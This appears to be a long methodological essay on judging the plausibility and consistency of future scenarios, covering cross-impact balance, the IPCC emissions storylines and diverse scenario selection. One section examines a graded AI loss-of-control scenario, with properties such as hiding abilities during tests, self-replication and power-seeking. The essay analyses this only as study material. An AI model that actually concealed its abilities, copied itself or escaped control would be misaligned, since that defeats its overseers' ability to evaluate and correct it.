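*Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2011) describes a nanotechnology project at Arizona State University that offers support for both views. The researchers wrote ten short descriptions of future products and asked scientists and engineers to vet them. One described a tattoo whose magnetic ink the wearer could rearrange with small electromagnets. An engineer explained, with equations, that magnets of that strength would pull the ink out of the skin instead of moving it sideways. The researchers removed the description. The engineer then designed a tattoo that a magnet could remove completely, which was plausible by the same calculations.

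The adjustable tattoo is the best case for the evidence view. The researchers found it believable enough to write about, and they were wrong for a reason that anyone with the right training could check. If plausibility were only what people accept, the engineer would have had nothing to correct. An evidence rubric also lets a critic object to one score without disputing the whole verdict.

But most of the vetting was less clear-cut. The scientists often began by saying that nobody was doing such work. The facilitator would then ask whether the device would work if researchers overcame a particular obstacle, so the answer depended partly on which obstacles the group agreed to assume away. Selin asks what plausibility can mean for claims that nobody can confirm, and regards the technical check as only a first layer. Another product was a drug for prisoners that a radio signal would activate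 if they crossed a boundary. A chemist may know whether it would work, but has no special knowledge of whether courts or the public would allow it. The project therefore invited social scientists, citizens, campaigners and policy specialists to comment on a website, and expected them to have different standards of plausibility. Selin wrote before the results were in.

*The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) examines how users judge the plausibility of scenarios, drawing on psychology, linguistics, narrative theory and the philosophy of science. It includes an experiment and explains how these judgments vary between scenario methods. If they do, the way planners build or present a scenario could make it seem more or less plausible to readers even when the evidence stays the same.

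Urueña López (2022) argues in *Anticipation and responsible innovation* that how far an exercise opens up thinking about the future depends partly on how participants negotiate what is implausible. His earlier article, *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019), distinguishes two roles for plausibility. As a methodological criterion, it limits which scenarios people consider. It can also enable them to think about futures they would otherwise ignore. *Anticipation and modal power* uses the term "modal power" for the power to influence what others find plausible.

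The strongest argument for the audience view is that a scenario cannot change a decision if the decision-makers dismiss it at once. The view also explains how much evidence is enough, which evidence alone does not settle. Uuk and colleagues' three raters read the same studies with the same rubric and still disagreed on 30 of the 75 scores.

Even so, the evidence should decide whether a scenario is plausible enough to include in a set. The leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center found commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, but this showed planners only what the leaders believed. An audience's beliefs are more useful for deciding how to present a scenario and how much argument it needs. First reactions can also change. According to the account Chermack and colleagues summarise, the centre later discussed an idea from the rejected scenarios, that NASA should link commercial and international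 partners, and this led to new alliances.

### When every link is plausible

If better experiments one day showed that all eight properties are highly plausible, nobody could reject the loss-of-control scenario on the grounds that AI systems lack one of them. But the scenario as a whole would not necessarily be highly plausible.

Grading each of the eight properties separately doesn't show how likely all eight are to be present together. The labels are not probabilities, but an example with probabilities shows the problem. If each property has a 90% chance of being present and the eight are independent, the chance that all are present is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If they all result from the same general improvement in AI, the chance could be as high as 90%. If the presence of one makes others less likely, it could be as low as 20%, because the chance that at least one is missing is at most eight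 times 10%, or 80%.

Uuk and colleagues recognise that the properties may reinforce each other. For instance, a model may need situational awareness before it can reliably hide its abilities in a test. But plausible parts may also be incompatible. In the earlier AI licence example, closed and open models were both plausible, but the leading models cannot be both at once. The evidence for the eight properties also comes from different models in different experiments, while the scenario requires one system to have them all. That system would also have to use its abilities against its developers, who would have to fail to stop it.

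For reasons like these, Uuk and colleagues decline to calculate a combined grade. They say that the accounts they read treat the properties as necessary but not jointly sufficient, and that no tested model shows how they combine. Yet they conclude that the evidence supports calling loss of control "weakly plausible", the same grade as the best-supported properties. If all eight are necessary, the scenario can't be more plausible than the least plausible of them, which was graded weakly implausible for the models of mid-2025. If some are not necessary, they should not be treated as required steps. For example, an AI system might escape control without copying itself. Their conclusion is reasonable as a summary of the research, which is how they intend it, but it is not a grade for the scenario.

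A broken link does not rule out the outcome either. People could still lose control by gradually handing decisions over to AI, for example, a route the paper leaves out.

Nordmann describes another trap, which he calls "plausibility squared". In a world where machines can read minds, it would be plausible for the police to arrest people before they commit a crime. The arrests sound reasonable only because the reader has already accepted the mind reading. The same thing happens in a long AI scenario if a rater judges each event on the assumption that all the earlier ones have occurred. Every event may get a good grade even as the scenario moves further from anything known. Nordmann advises stating the assumptions openly or bringing the claim back to trends in the present world.

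### Futures that nobody can test yet

Some parts of a scenario lack evidence because researchers looked and found none, and others because nobody could have looked. The tests above treat missing evidence very differently.

| Test | What happens when evidence is missing |
|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | "Speculative" is the nearest label, which also covers bad studies and conflicting ones |
| Wiek and colleagues | With no supporting signs, the scenario is not plausible enough |
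| IAMC | If a scenario does not report a quantity, IAMC records that no check was possible |
| Barnett and colleagues | The model gives a 3 when it really cannot tell, so the story passes |

The problem is especially serious for dangerous abilities. The most realistic way to find out whether an AI system can spread across the internet would be to let it try. Uuk and colleagues warn that for such properties, responsible research may never achieve high external validity. Their rubric partly allows for this, because a study can earn the top label with reasonable scores on the other two questions. But it also lists testing replication only in separate pieces as an example of insufficient coverage. An experiment designed to be safe could therefore lose marks for both external validity and coverage.

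Abilities that may appear only in more advanced systems are harder still to assess. No experiment can test a system that does not exist, so the support has to come from theory. Uuk and colleagues mention a mathematical proof that, for certain kinds of AI agent, the best way to pursue most goals is to seek power by keeping options open. They do not grade the proof, because the rubric covers only experiments. They add that weak results from current systems do not refute the theoretical arguments, and that regulators should adjust how much evidence they expect for different kinds of risk.

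This allowance is fair but needs a limit, because anyone predicting a catastrophe could ask for it. Nordmann mentions the fear that an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. The enormous consequences don't make that scenario plausible. High stakes are a good reason to look for evidence, but the grade should not rise until some is found.

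A rubric could at least have a separate label for untested scenarios, so that planners do not discard them as if they had failed a test. Planners could also borrow a method from the nanotechnology project, in which scientists drew up a roadmap for each product, listing current research, obstacles and rough dates for overcoming them. Nobody could test the finished product, but people could check over the years whether the early steps were happening. A roadmap for an AI scenario could similarly list what researchers should expect to see first if the scenario were on its way.

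A roadmap can only cover scenarios that somebody has already thought of. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, argues for going beyond both probability and plausibility, and changes the workshop method so that participants consider extreme values and come to expect surprises. A controlled experiment supported the change. For futures without precedent, this may help more than further grading.

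## Testing the internal consistency of the climate panel's emissions storylines

Grading the parts of a scenario one at a time, as Uuk and colleagues did with their eight properties, does not show whether the parts fit together. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains a way to test this, called cross-impact balance, which Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001 and published in full in 2006. Experts score how much each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. A computer then adds up the scores for every combination of states and picks out the combinations whose states support each other. Climate researchers have used the method to test storylines their field had long relied on.

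### Scoring a scenario step by step

To show how this works, the AI example needs rivalry between developers (high or low) in place of the choice between open and closed models. The other two factors are still progress and safeguards, so there are still eight combinations.

For each pair of factors, an expert answers a question such as this: knowing nothing else about the future, would fast progress make high rivalry more likely, less likely or neither, and how strongly? The answer is usually a whole number from -3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). An analyst might give these scores:

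| State | Effect on the next factor |
|---|---|
| Fast progress | High rivalry +2, low rivalry -2 |
| Slow progress | High rivalry -1, low rivalry +1 |
| High rivalry | Weak safeguards +2, strong safeguards -2 |
| Low rivalry | Weak safeguards -1, strong safeguards +1 |
| Weak safeguards | Fast progress +1, slow progress -1 |
| Strong safeguards | Fast progress -1, slow progress +1 |

The reasoning could be that fast progress makes it more valuable to be first, that developers in a race cut back on testing, and that less testing lets them release models sooner. All the other direct influences are zero. The scores in each row add up to zero, which Weimer-Jehle recommends because anything that promotes one state holds back the alternatives.

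The next step is to take a scenario and add up the scores that reach each state. The total for state l of factor j is

T_j(l) = Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l)

Here z_i is the state of factor i in the scenario, and C_ij(z_i, l) is the score for that state's effect on state l of factor j. The sum runs over all the other factors. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state's total is at least as high as that of any other state of that factor. If the chosen state's total is lower, its shortfall is the gap between that total and the highest one. The scenario's inconsistency score is its largest shortfall.

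In the scenario "fast, high, strong", fast progress gives high rivalry +2 and low rivalry -2, so high rivalry passes. High rivalry gives strong safeguards -2 and weak safeguards +2, a shortfall of 4. Strong safeguards give fast progress -1 and slow progress +1, a shortfall of 2. The inconsistency score is therefore 4. The same sums for all eight scenarios give this table:

| Scenario | Progress shortfall | Rivalry shortfall | Safeguards shortfall | Inconsistency score |
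|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, weak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, high, strong | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast, low, weak | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fast, low, strong | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Slow, high, weak | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Slow, high, strong | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow, low, weak | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow, low, strong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only "fast, high, weak" and "slow, low, strong" survive.

Each factor in this example receives scores from just one other, so no scores need to be added together. Weimer-Jehle illustrates the addition with five people who influence each other's opinion of a statement. Tom thinks very highly of Helen and fairly highly of Max. Helen agreeing with the statement contributes +3 to Tom agreeing, and Max disagreeing contributes -2. The total is +1 for agreeing, 0 for being indifferent and -1 for disagreeing, so a scenario in which Tom is indifferent has a shortfall of 1. Morphological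 analysis strikes out every combination that contains an impossible pair, so it cannot weigh Helen's influence against Max's.

Five people who each hold one of three opinions can form 3^5 = 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither directly influences the other. A group discussing the scenarios could easily miss such a link.

### How the analyst's scores decide the outcome

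In the AI example, no scenario with fast progress and strong safeguards survived, because the analyst's own scores ruled the combination out. Nobody looked at any evidence about AI to reach this result, so it does not show that the world cannot have both.

Suppose a second analyst disagrees on two points. This analyst thinks customers demand safe products, so high rivalry gives strong safeguards +1 and weak safeguards -1. The analyst also thinks strong safeguards don't affect speed, so they give 0 to both fast and slow progress. "Fast, high, strong" then becomes consistent, "fast, high, weak" is inconsistent, and "slow, low, strong" remains consistent, so every remaining scenario has strong safeguards. The government department considering a licence for AI developers would get a warning from the first analyst and reassurance from the second, although both calculated correctly.

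An inconsistency score therefore measures how well a scenario fits a set of beliefs about cause and effect. It is evidence about the future only to the extent that those beliefs are right.

### The four storylines

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES), with four main storylines about how the world might develop. In A1, incomes rise rapidly, and its three variants rely on fossil fuels (A1FI), on other energy sources (A1T) or on a balance of the two (A1B). In A2, the world is divided into self-reliant regions and its population keeps growing. In B1, regions grow more alike and turn to cleaner technology. In B2, the world relies on local solutions to environmental and social problems. Climate researchers used greenhouse gas emissions from these scenarios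 to project temperatures and rainfall.

The IPCC (2007) defined storylines as "qualitative, internally consistent narratives". For SRES, this consistency depended largely on the writing team's judgement. The IPCC explains, for example, that the team judged one population projection to be consistent with two of the four storylines. Computer models were then used to turn the storylines into numbers, which gave a partial check. This can reveal a contradiction between population, income and energy use if the model calculates all three, but misses contradictions involving factors the model leaves out, such as the quality of government.

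Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, checked the published storylines with cross-impact balance. They broke the storylines into factors and states, scored the influences between them, and calculated how consistent each storyline was. They also ranked the many other possible combinations of the same factors, including those for which the IPCC had written no storyline.

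The four storylines varied widely in internal consistency. Schweizer had done an earlier version of the analysis for a doctoral thesis, and describes the results in the *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*. Some SRES scenarios described self-reinforcing trends that could last. Others were unstable and described a world moving from one condition to another. Schweizer concludes that the scenarios are not equally plausible descriptions of long-term trends, although the IPCC had presented them as such.

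This conclusion is sound if it is limited to the long term. A combination whose parts work against each other is a poor description of a whole century, but it could still occur temporarily. A scenario's plausibility also depends on the evidence for it, which a consistency score leaves out.

Schweizer and Kriegler also found that storylines with highly carbon-intensive development were underrepresented in the set, although the method rated futures of that type as consistent. In Schweizer's earlier version, some of these futures were perfectly consistent, stayed so when the scores changed, and might have had higher emissions than any SRES scenario. SRES does include variants of A1 that follow the carbon-intensive path of coal-rich countries, but someone reading only the four main storylines could have underestimated how many routes lead to very high emissions.

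Schweizer points out that global emissions had recently been rising as fast as the highest rates the IPCC considered. This is encouraging for the method but only weakly confirms it, because a few years of rapid growth are little evidence for a scenario that runs to 2100.

The consistency of the A1T scenarios, which had the lowest emissions, depended much more on the scores. These scenarios became substantially more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on clean and efficient energy. Their apparent consistency therefore depended on a judgement about how well policy works, which many readers of climate scenarios disagree about. Schweizer recommends making energy and emissions policies explicit factors, so that readers can at least see this judgement.

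### From four storylines to 1.6 million combinations

Climate researchers soon tried the method on the successors to SRES, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, while these were still in development. The pathways differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions (the challenge to mitigation) and to cope with a changed climate (the challenge to adaptation). In three of the five types, the challenges are both low, both medium or both high. In the other two, one challenge is much greater than the other.

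This time the researchers chose the factors by asking 74 experts which social and economic factors mattered most for the two challenges. Twenty-five replied in time. The researchers kept the factors that at least a quarter of respondents had chosen, among them income per person (84%), extreme poverty (76%), population (68%) and quality of governance (52%). Educational attainment fell just short, at 24%, but they included it because workshop participants had discussed it at length. This gave 13 factors.

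Each of the 13 factors had a low, a medium and a high state, which makes 3^13 = 1,594,323 combinations. The matrix needed only 1,404 scores, nine for each of the 13 × 12 = 156 ordered pairs of factors. No single expert could judge all of these well, so 19 experts each supplied between 108 and 216 scores in their own fields. Those who did this at a workshop took an hour or less to give 108 scores.

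Software then scored every combination, and the researchers kept the 1,000 most consistent, or about one in 1,600. These had inconsistency scores from 0 to 9, so a strict test would have rejected many of them. All five types of pathway appeared among them, but in 850 the two challenges were both low, both medium or both high. Only 150 belonged to the two mixed types.

Because several experts had scored the same influences, the researchers could split the scores into two panels and run the analysis twice. In both runs, poor governance went with a high challenge to adaptation. Modelling alone might have missed this, because the quality of governance is hard to put into a numerical model. The panels disagreed about innovation. One panel's scores produced a divided world with plenty of clean technology but poor governance, in which innovation helped to cut emissions but did little for people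 exposed to the changing climate. Innovation did not have the same role in the results from the other panel's scores. Researchers who had consulted only the first panel could have mistaken the divided world for a firm result.

The share of people living on coasts was also a problem in the experiment because it hardly interacted with the other factors. Few scores recorded an influence on it, so none of its states was more consistent than another. Cross-impact balance can sort futures by consistency only where the factors influence each other, and a scenario writer has to choose states for loosely connected factors in some other way.

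### The case for a matrix

A scenario is traceable if an outsider can find out which states its writers considered, how they thought the factors influence each other, why they combined the states as they did, and why they chose these scenarios and no others. Workshop storylines rarely include all of this information, but a published matrix includes most of it, so critics can challenge specific judgments. For example, a critic of the first AI matrix can dispute the +2 from high rivalry to weak safeguards, change it, and see how the results differ. The numbers are much more useful if the experts also write down their reasons, because critics then know what argument they need to answer.

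The calculation is also repeatable, because the same matrix gives the same consistent scenarios whoever runs it. But a new group of experts might fill in the matrix differently, as the disagreement about innovation shows.

Lloyd and Schweizer (2014), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue on philosophical grounds that cross-impact balance is more objective than traditional approaches that rely on intuition. They point out that climate projections depend on assumptions about society, so subjective storylines give the projections a subjective basis. They conclude that scenario methods used in scientific assessments should be objective in all seven senses, because the climate exists independently of what anyone thinks about it.

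The last step of the argument is the least convincing. The climate's response to a tonne of carbon dioxide does not depend on opinion, but future emissions depend partly on choices people have not yet made, so no measurement taken today could settle which storyline is right. A matrix can improve the procedure by making it open and even-handed, but that does not make the content objective in the way a temperature record is. Schweizer also worked on the SRES test, so the argument comes from a user of the method, not an outside reviewer.

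A computer can also check combinations that nobody would think of discussing. Groups working intuitively tend to begin with a few themes and fill in the details, while the matrix treats every combination the same way. The gap in SRES is the best evidence that this matters. In *Telling better stories*, a commentary on Schweizer and Kriegler's study, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded that the method should be useful for building the next climate scenarios.

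The main practical drawback is the amount of work. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, reduced it by having a language model play all the experts. They applied this to Germany's energy transition up to 2050, using 15 factors with three states each, which gives over 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. The model simulated five specialists, from policy to public behaviour, who had to argue before agreeing on each score. An auditor could trace any score to the discussion behind it, but the transcripts exceed 250,000 words and few readers will check many scores. Because one model plays all five specialists, they may also share its blind spots, even when they argue vigorously.

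### Scores are still opinions

The most common objection is that cross-impact balance turns opinions into numbers and then treats the numbers as data. Weimer-Jehle, who invented the method, accepts part of this. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023), he lists as a limitation that the method studies mental models of reality and not reality itself. Kemp-Benedict warned that the worldviews of the people who fill in the matrix influence the results, and that the formal appearance of the analysis can hide this.

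Defenders of the matrix correctly reply that intuitive scenarios rest on the same opinions without showing them. This is a good reason to prefer a matrix to an undocumented discussion, but writing the opinions down does not make them any better. Experts who have to agree on one score may also follow the majority or the most senior person present, and the finished matrix will not record who disagreed.

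Analysts can at least test how much the scores matter by comparing panels, as in the follow-up study, or by varying the scores at random. Ross and Ross have their simulated experts rate their confidence in each score from 1 to 5. The computer then adds random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for scores given with the most confidence and 1.5 for those given with the least. A scenario that stays consistent in most runs counts as robust.

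This test works well for slips and close calls but badly for mistakes that all the experts share. If they are all sure that rivalry weakens safeguards, the errors will be small, and an error of about 0.2 will almost never close the 4-point gap that rules out "fast, high, strong". The exclusion will look robust because the experts were confident. A second panel with different assumptions would be a stronger check than thousands of random runs with the first panel.

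Scoring factors in pairs also makes it hard to represent an effect that depends on a third factor. High rivalry might weaken safeguards only when progress is fast, because slow progress leaves time for testing, but a single score for rivalry's effect on safeguards has to cover both cases. Experts can redefine the factors to avoid this, but only if they notice the problem. Ross and Ross add that even a scenario with balanced scores may not make a coherent story, so someone still has to read it to check.

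### A preference for worlds that reinforce themselves

Both remaining scenarios in the AI example are extreme, with no mixed futures left. In one, fast progress, rivalry and weak safeguards reinforce each other, and in the other, their opposites do. Weimer-Jehle's book treats such two-sided results as a known difficulty and offers special methods for analysing them. The follow-up study showed a milder form of the same tendency, since the two challenges moved together in 85% of the combinations it kept.

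This preference is reasonable for long-term trends, because a combination's parts should not constantly undermine each other if it is to last for decades. It is less reasonable for a planner concerned with the next five years, when a government could easily face fast progress, strong safeguards and growing pressure to weaken those safeguards. That future is inconsistent by the first analyst's scores, but it may be the one in which a licensing decision would matter most.

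Analysts can soften the rule by accepting small shortfalls. In the AI example, allowing a score of 2 would bring back "slow, high, weak" and "slow, low, weak", but no scenario with fast progress and strong safeguards. Analysts could also choose scenarios by how much they differ from each other instead of by how consistent they are, or use consistency only to remove the least consistent ones.

The preference is most dangerous when someone uses the surviving scenarios to estimate risk. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities are problematic for this purpose, and develops a probabilistic version. A cautious risk estimate may be higher than the true risk but should not be lower. Suppose that "fast, low, weak" has a 5% chance of happening and would end in a serious accident. Its inconsistency score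 of 4 would remove it from the set, and the risk estimate would omit that 5%.

### Where the transitions go

The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to identify "possible stable futures". A world that keeps changing may have no such future. Suppose the first analyst changes only the scores for the effect of safeguards on progress. Weak safeguards now lead to accidents and a public backlash, so they score +1 for slow progress and -1 for fast progress. Strong safeguards build trust, so their scores are the reverse. None of the eight scenarios is consistent any more, even though the reasoning behind the scores is sensible.

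The method has a partial answer to this. Weimer-Jehle describes a procedure called succession, in which the computer switches every inconsistent factor to its best-supported state, recalculates, and repeats. It either arrives at a consistent scenario or goes round in a cycle. With the new scores, "fast, high, weak" leads to a cycle of six scenarios:

1. Fast, high, weak
2. Slow, high, weak, after accidents hold back progress
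3. Slow, low, weak, as rivalry fades
4. Slow, low, strong, once developers have time for testing
5. Fast, low, strong, as trust returns
6. Fast, high, strong, as rivalry picks up again and begins to weaken the safeguards

An analyst who looked only for consistent scenarios would find none, but examining the cycles as well would reveal a boom, a backlash and a recovery, which might form the basis of a very useful scenario. That scenario would include two periods of fast progress with strong safeguards.

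However, the steps have no dates, and the cycles can depend on the rule for switching. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules, including one that changes only the factor with the largest shortfall. All four lead to the same consistent scenarios but not necessarily to the same cycles. The order of events therefore needs support from outside the matrix, such as evidence that public backlash affects AI companies faster than new safety rules do.

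Researchers have since tried to add time to the method. In *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023), for instance, Ross and Ross calculate a linked series of scenarios at five-year intervals from 2025 to 2050. Random shocks can push a factor from one state to another, and the uncertainty in the scores grows for later years. But these shocks are variations around relationships that the experts have already described. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their version does not model a break in which the relationships themselves change, and that modelling one would require fundamental changes to the method. In the AI example, a treaty that ended the race between developers would be such a break, because fast progress might then no longer lead to rivalry.

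## Choosing a few contrasting scenarios from a large pool

Consistency checks can leave far more scenarios than anyone can use. The follow-up study of the climate pathways kept 1,000, and the four most consistent might be nearly identical. Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2016), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, describe a way to pick the scenarios that differ most from one another. They turned this method into a program called OLDFAR. CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership, used it with local organisations in four regions.

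### From 36 combinations to four scenarios

In one of these exercises, held in Ha Long, Vietnam, in November 2013, 30 people from government, business, universities, campaign groups and the media wrote scenarios for Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam up to 2050 (Mason-D'Croz, Vervoort and colleagues, 2016, *Multi-factor, multi-state, multi-model scenarios*). Working in pairs, they listed nearly 150 things that could affect food, rural incomes and the environment, and grouped these into 34. Each person then voted for the three most relevant and the three most uncertain. This narrowed the list to four factors, and small groups gave each factor two or three extreme states.

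| Factor | States |
|---|---|
| Agricultural investment | High public and private; high private only; low |
| Enforcement and regional collaboration | Strong; weak |
| Land degradation | Low; high |
| Markets | Common and regulated; unregulated; closed |

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. To remove the incompatible ones, participants graded pairs of states as impossible, uncertain or possible. They did not grade how likely a pair was, because they wanted to keep unlikely futures in the pool. Grading a pair as impossible removes every combination that contains it. If weak enforcement ruled out a common, regulated market, for instance, six of the 36 combinations would go. Participants ended up with 21 combinations.

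There are 5,985 ways to choose four scenarios from 21, too many to compare by hand, so OLDFAR selected six very different scenarios and the participants voted for four of them. The participants then wrote a story for each scenario by working backwards from its future to the present, and two teams of modellers quantified the results. Officials and other planners have since used the scenarios for investment proposals in Vietnam, a plan to adapt Cambodia's farming to climate change, and a social development programme in Laos.

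Mason-D'Croz and colleagues believe the vote gave participants a sense of ownership. The vote could also have undone some of the program's work, since people can vote out a future they dislike. This group did keep one bleak scenario, "Buffalo, Buffalo", in which corruption weakens governments and food production falls. But nobody compared the set with one the participants had chosen without the program, so we can't tell from this exercise how much the program helped. All three inventors of the method also co-wrote the account.

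### Total distance and smallest distance

The simplest measure of how far apart two scenarios are is the number of factors on which they differ:

d(s, t) = the number of factors j for which s_j ≠ t_j

Here s_j and t_j are the states of factor j in scenarios s and t. The total distance of a set is the sum of d over all pairs of scenarios. The smallest distance is the value of d for the two most similar scenarios.

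These two measures can give different results, as in the original AI example. Each scenario can be written as three digits, with 0 for slow progress, closed models or weak safeguards, and 1 for fast progress, open models or strong safeguards. "Fast, open, weak" becomes 110, and the eight scenarios are the corners of a cube. The distance between two scenarios is the number of edges on the shortest route between them.

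| Set | Distances between the six pairs | Total distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 000, 111, 001, 110 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 12 | 1 |

In the second set, scenarios 000 and 001 are near-duplicates that differ only in their safeguards, and so are 110 and 111. This doesn't show in the total because the set also contains two pairs of complete opposites, which offset the small differences. A planner who looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer the first set, even though its four futures are clearly different and the second set has only two futures, each in two versions.

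The smallest distance between scenarios also has a weakness, because it depends only on the closest pair. A sensible rule is to maximise the smallest distance first and use the total distance to break ties.

The same counts work for the four scenarios from Ha Long:

| | Buffalo, Buffalo | The Doreki Dragon | Tigers on a Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land of the Golden Mekong | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Buffalo, Buffalo | | 2 | 4 |
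| The Doreki Dragon | | | 3 |

The total is 17 and the smallest distance is 2. Four scenarios chosen from all 36 combinations could reach a total of 18, only one more, with every pair differing on three factors. The participants had only 21 combinations to choose from, so such a set may not have been available.

The missing point concerns enforcement, which is weak only in "Buffalo, Buffalo". That scenario also has high land degradation and unregulated markets. A ministry whose plan depends on enforcement could learn from it that the plan fails in a generally bad future, but not whether weak enforcement alone would make it fail.

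OLDFAR counts differences between pairs, and Mason-D'Croz and colleagues explain that it also makes third- and fourth-order comparisons, which involve more than two elements at a time. They contrast this with measures that treat the labels of the states as numbers. If common, unregulated and closed markets are numbered 1, 2 and 3, subtracting the numbers puts closed markets twice as far from common markets as unregulated ones are, only because of the order in which they were listed.

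### What difference costs in consistency

A scenario that differs greatly from the others may also be less consistent. *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (Tietje, 2005) develops three ways to find a small set once experts have rated how well the states fit together. One looks for "locally efficient" scenarios, roughly those more consistent than their close neighbours. Another uses a measure of distance across all the factors.

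In the first analyst's cross-impact scores for progress, rivalry and safeguards, consistency and diversity conflict once the planner adds a third scenario. The two consistent scenarios, "fast, high, weak" and "slow, low, strong", are opposites, so a set of just these two is fully consistent and as diverse as possible. "Slow, high, weak" has an inconsistency score of only 2, but it differs from "fast, high, weak" on just one factor. If every pair in a set of three has to differ on at least two factors, the planner must drop one of the two consistent scenarios and accept at least one scenario with a score of 4.

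*Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* proposes to manage this conflict with three figures: normal distribution, consistency and "differentiability". Planners adjust their selection over several rounds until the three are in balance. The managing directors of an international engineering company did this over eight workshops and built the resulting scenarios into their strategy. With these figures, managers should at least notice what they are giving up. They still have to decide how much inconsistency to accept for a more distinctive scenario, and one company's experience isn't enough to show where that limit should be.

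Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, point out that maximising distance can also leave out a state altogether, even one that the participants considered plausible and relevant. Their method looks for the smallest set of scenarios in which every state appears at least once. If several sets of that size qualify, it selects the one whose least consistent scenario is as consistent as possible.

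They illustrate this with a Finnish electricity company. One version of the example has three factors: the type of competition, with four states, and customer turnover and technology, with three each. The set needs at least four scenarios to cover every type of competition, because each scenario can contain only one. Each pair of states is rated from -3 to +3, and a scenario's consistency is the average of its ratings. In the selected set, all four scenarios score 2.33. As with distance, a set's average can be high even when some of its members are weak. Another set averages 2.42 but is rejected because two of its scenarios score only 2.

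The selected set leaves out the two most consistent scenarios, which score 3 and 2.67. Among the six best combinations, one state of customer turnover and one state of technology each appear in only a single, less consistent scenario, and including those states means leaving out the top two.

Requiring every state to appear is a weak test when factors have only two states. In the AI cube, scenarios 000 and 111 together contain all six states, so the method would stop at two scenarios and never combine fast progress with closed models. A stricter test counts pairs of states, as in the analysis of the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030.

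Seeve and Vilkkumaa also describe a real project for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which keeps essential goods and services available in a crisis. The project had ten factors with four states each, or about a million combinations, and a computer selected the 10,000 most consistent. The method could have produced four scenarios that together contained every state. But the client wanted five, and wanted some of them to include states that might not appear in any of the 10,000. The team therefore chose the scenarios by eye from a map on which similar combinations lay close together.

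The map was easier to discuss than a list, but it showed ten factors in two dimensions and captured only about 31% of the variation between the combinations. Two of the final five scenarios looked more alike on the map than they were. Planners who use such a map should count the factors on which the scenarios differ before choosing a final set.

### Different assumptions, same result

Distances between combinations measure how much the scenarios' assumptions differ, but a decision-maker may care more about how much their outcomes differ. "Buffalo, Buffalo" and "Tigers on a Train" differ on all four factors, but the modellers gave them similar growth in crop productivity. Someone planning for crop yields could treat them almost as one scenario, but the population grows much faster in "Buffalo, Buffalo", so someone planning for food per person would need to keep them separate.

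Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer (2016), in *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios*, studied this using a database of 432 scenarios. To build it, they gave each of seven drivers, such as productivity growth and the supply of fossil fuels, two or three alternatives and ran a model of the world economy for every combination. None of the scenarios included climate policy. In 15% of them, emissions were high enough that warming would probably exceed 4°C by 2100.

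To find out how many different routes led to high emissions, the researchers used an algorithm that searches for assumptions typical of a chosen group of scenarios. Once it had found one "family", they kept those scenarios in the database but relabelled them as no longer of interest, so that the next search would avoid them and look for a different route. They stopped when fewer than half the scenarios in any new family would have had high emissions.

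They found four families. All had plentiful fossil fuels and energy-intensive habits, but they differed in other ways:

| Family | Productivity growth in the leading country | Other assumption | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Other countries catch up slowly or moderately | Fairly high |
| 2 | Medium | Few low-carbon technologies | Fairly low |
| 3 | Fast | Other countries catch up fast | High |
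| 4 | Medium | Low energy efficiency | Fairly low |

Together, the families contain 88% of the high-emission scenarios, and 89% of the scenarios in them have high emissions.

Planners have to decide which outcomes matter before they can say whether two scenarios are duplicates. A set with one scenario from each family would look diverse to an economist, but a scientist who needed only the emissions would get four scenarios with nearly the same emissions. A finance ministry would still want both a rich and a poor high-emission world, since the poor one would have less money for cutting emissions and coping with the damage.

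Choosing by outcome alone could also mislead readers. If the set had only one high-emission scenario, probably one with rapid growth, readers might conclude that slow growth would keep emissions down, although families 2 and 4 show that it might not.

The number of families also depends on the model. Guivarch and colleagues found seven routes to a future with fairly low emissions and low incomes in poor countries, but only one to a future with high emissions and higher incomes there. They attribute this to the model's structure, in which heavy energy use raises prices and slows growth, especially in developing countries. Another model might reveal more routes.

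### Looking for the ways a policy fails

When planners already have a policy to test, the most important outcome is whether it fails. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) addresses the problem that computer simulations produce far more scenarios than decision-makers can use. It combines one approach that selects scenarios exposing a proposed policy's weaknesses with another that selects diverse scenarios.

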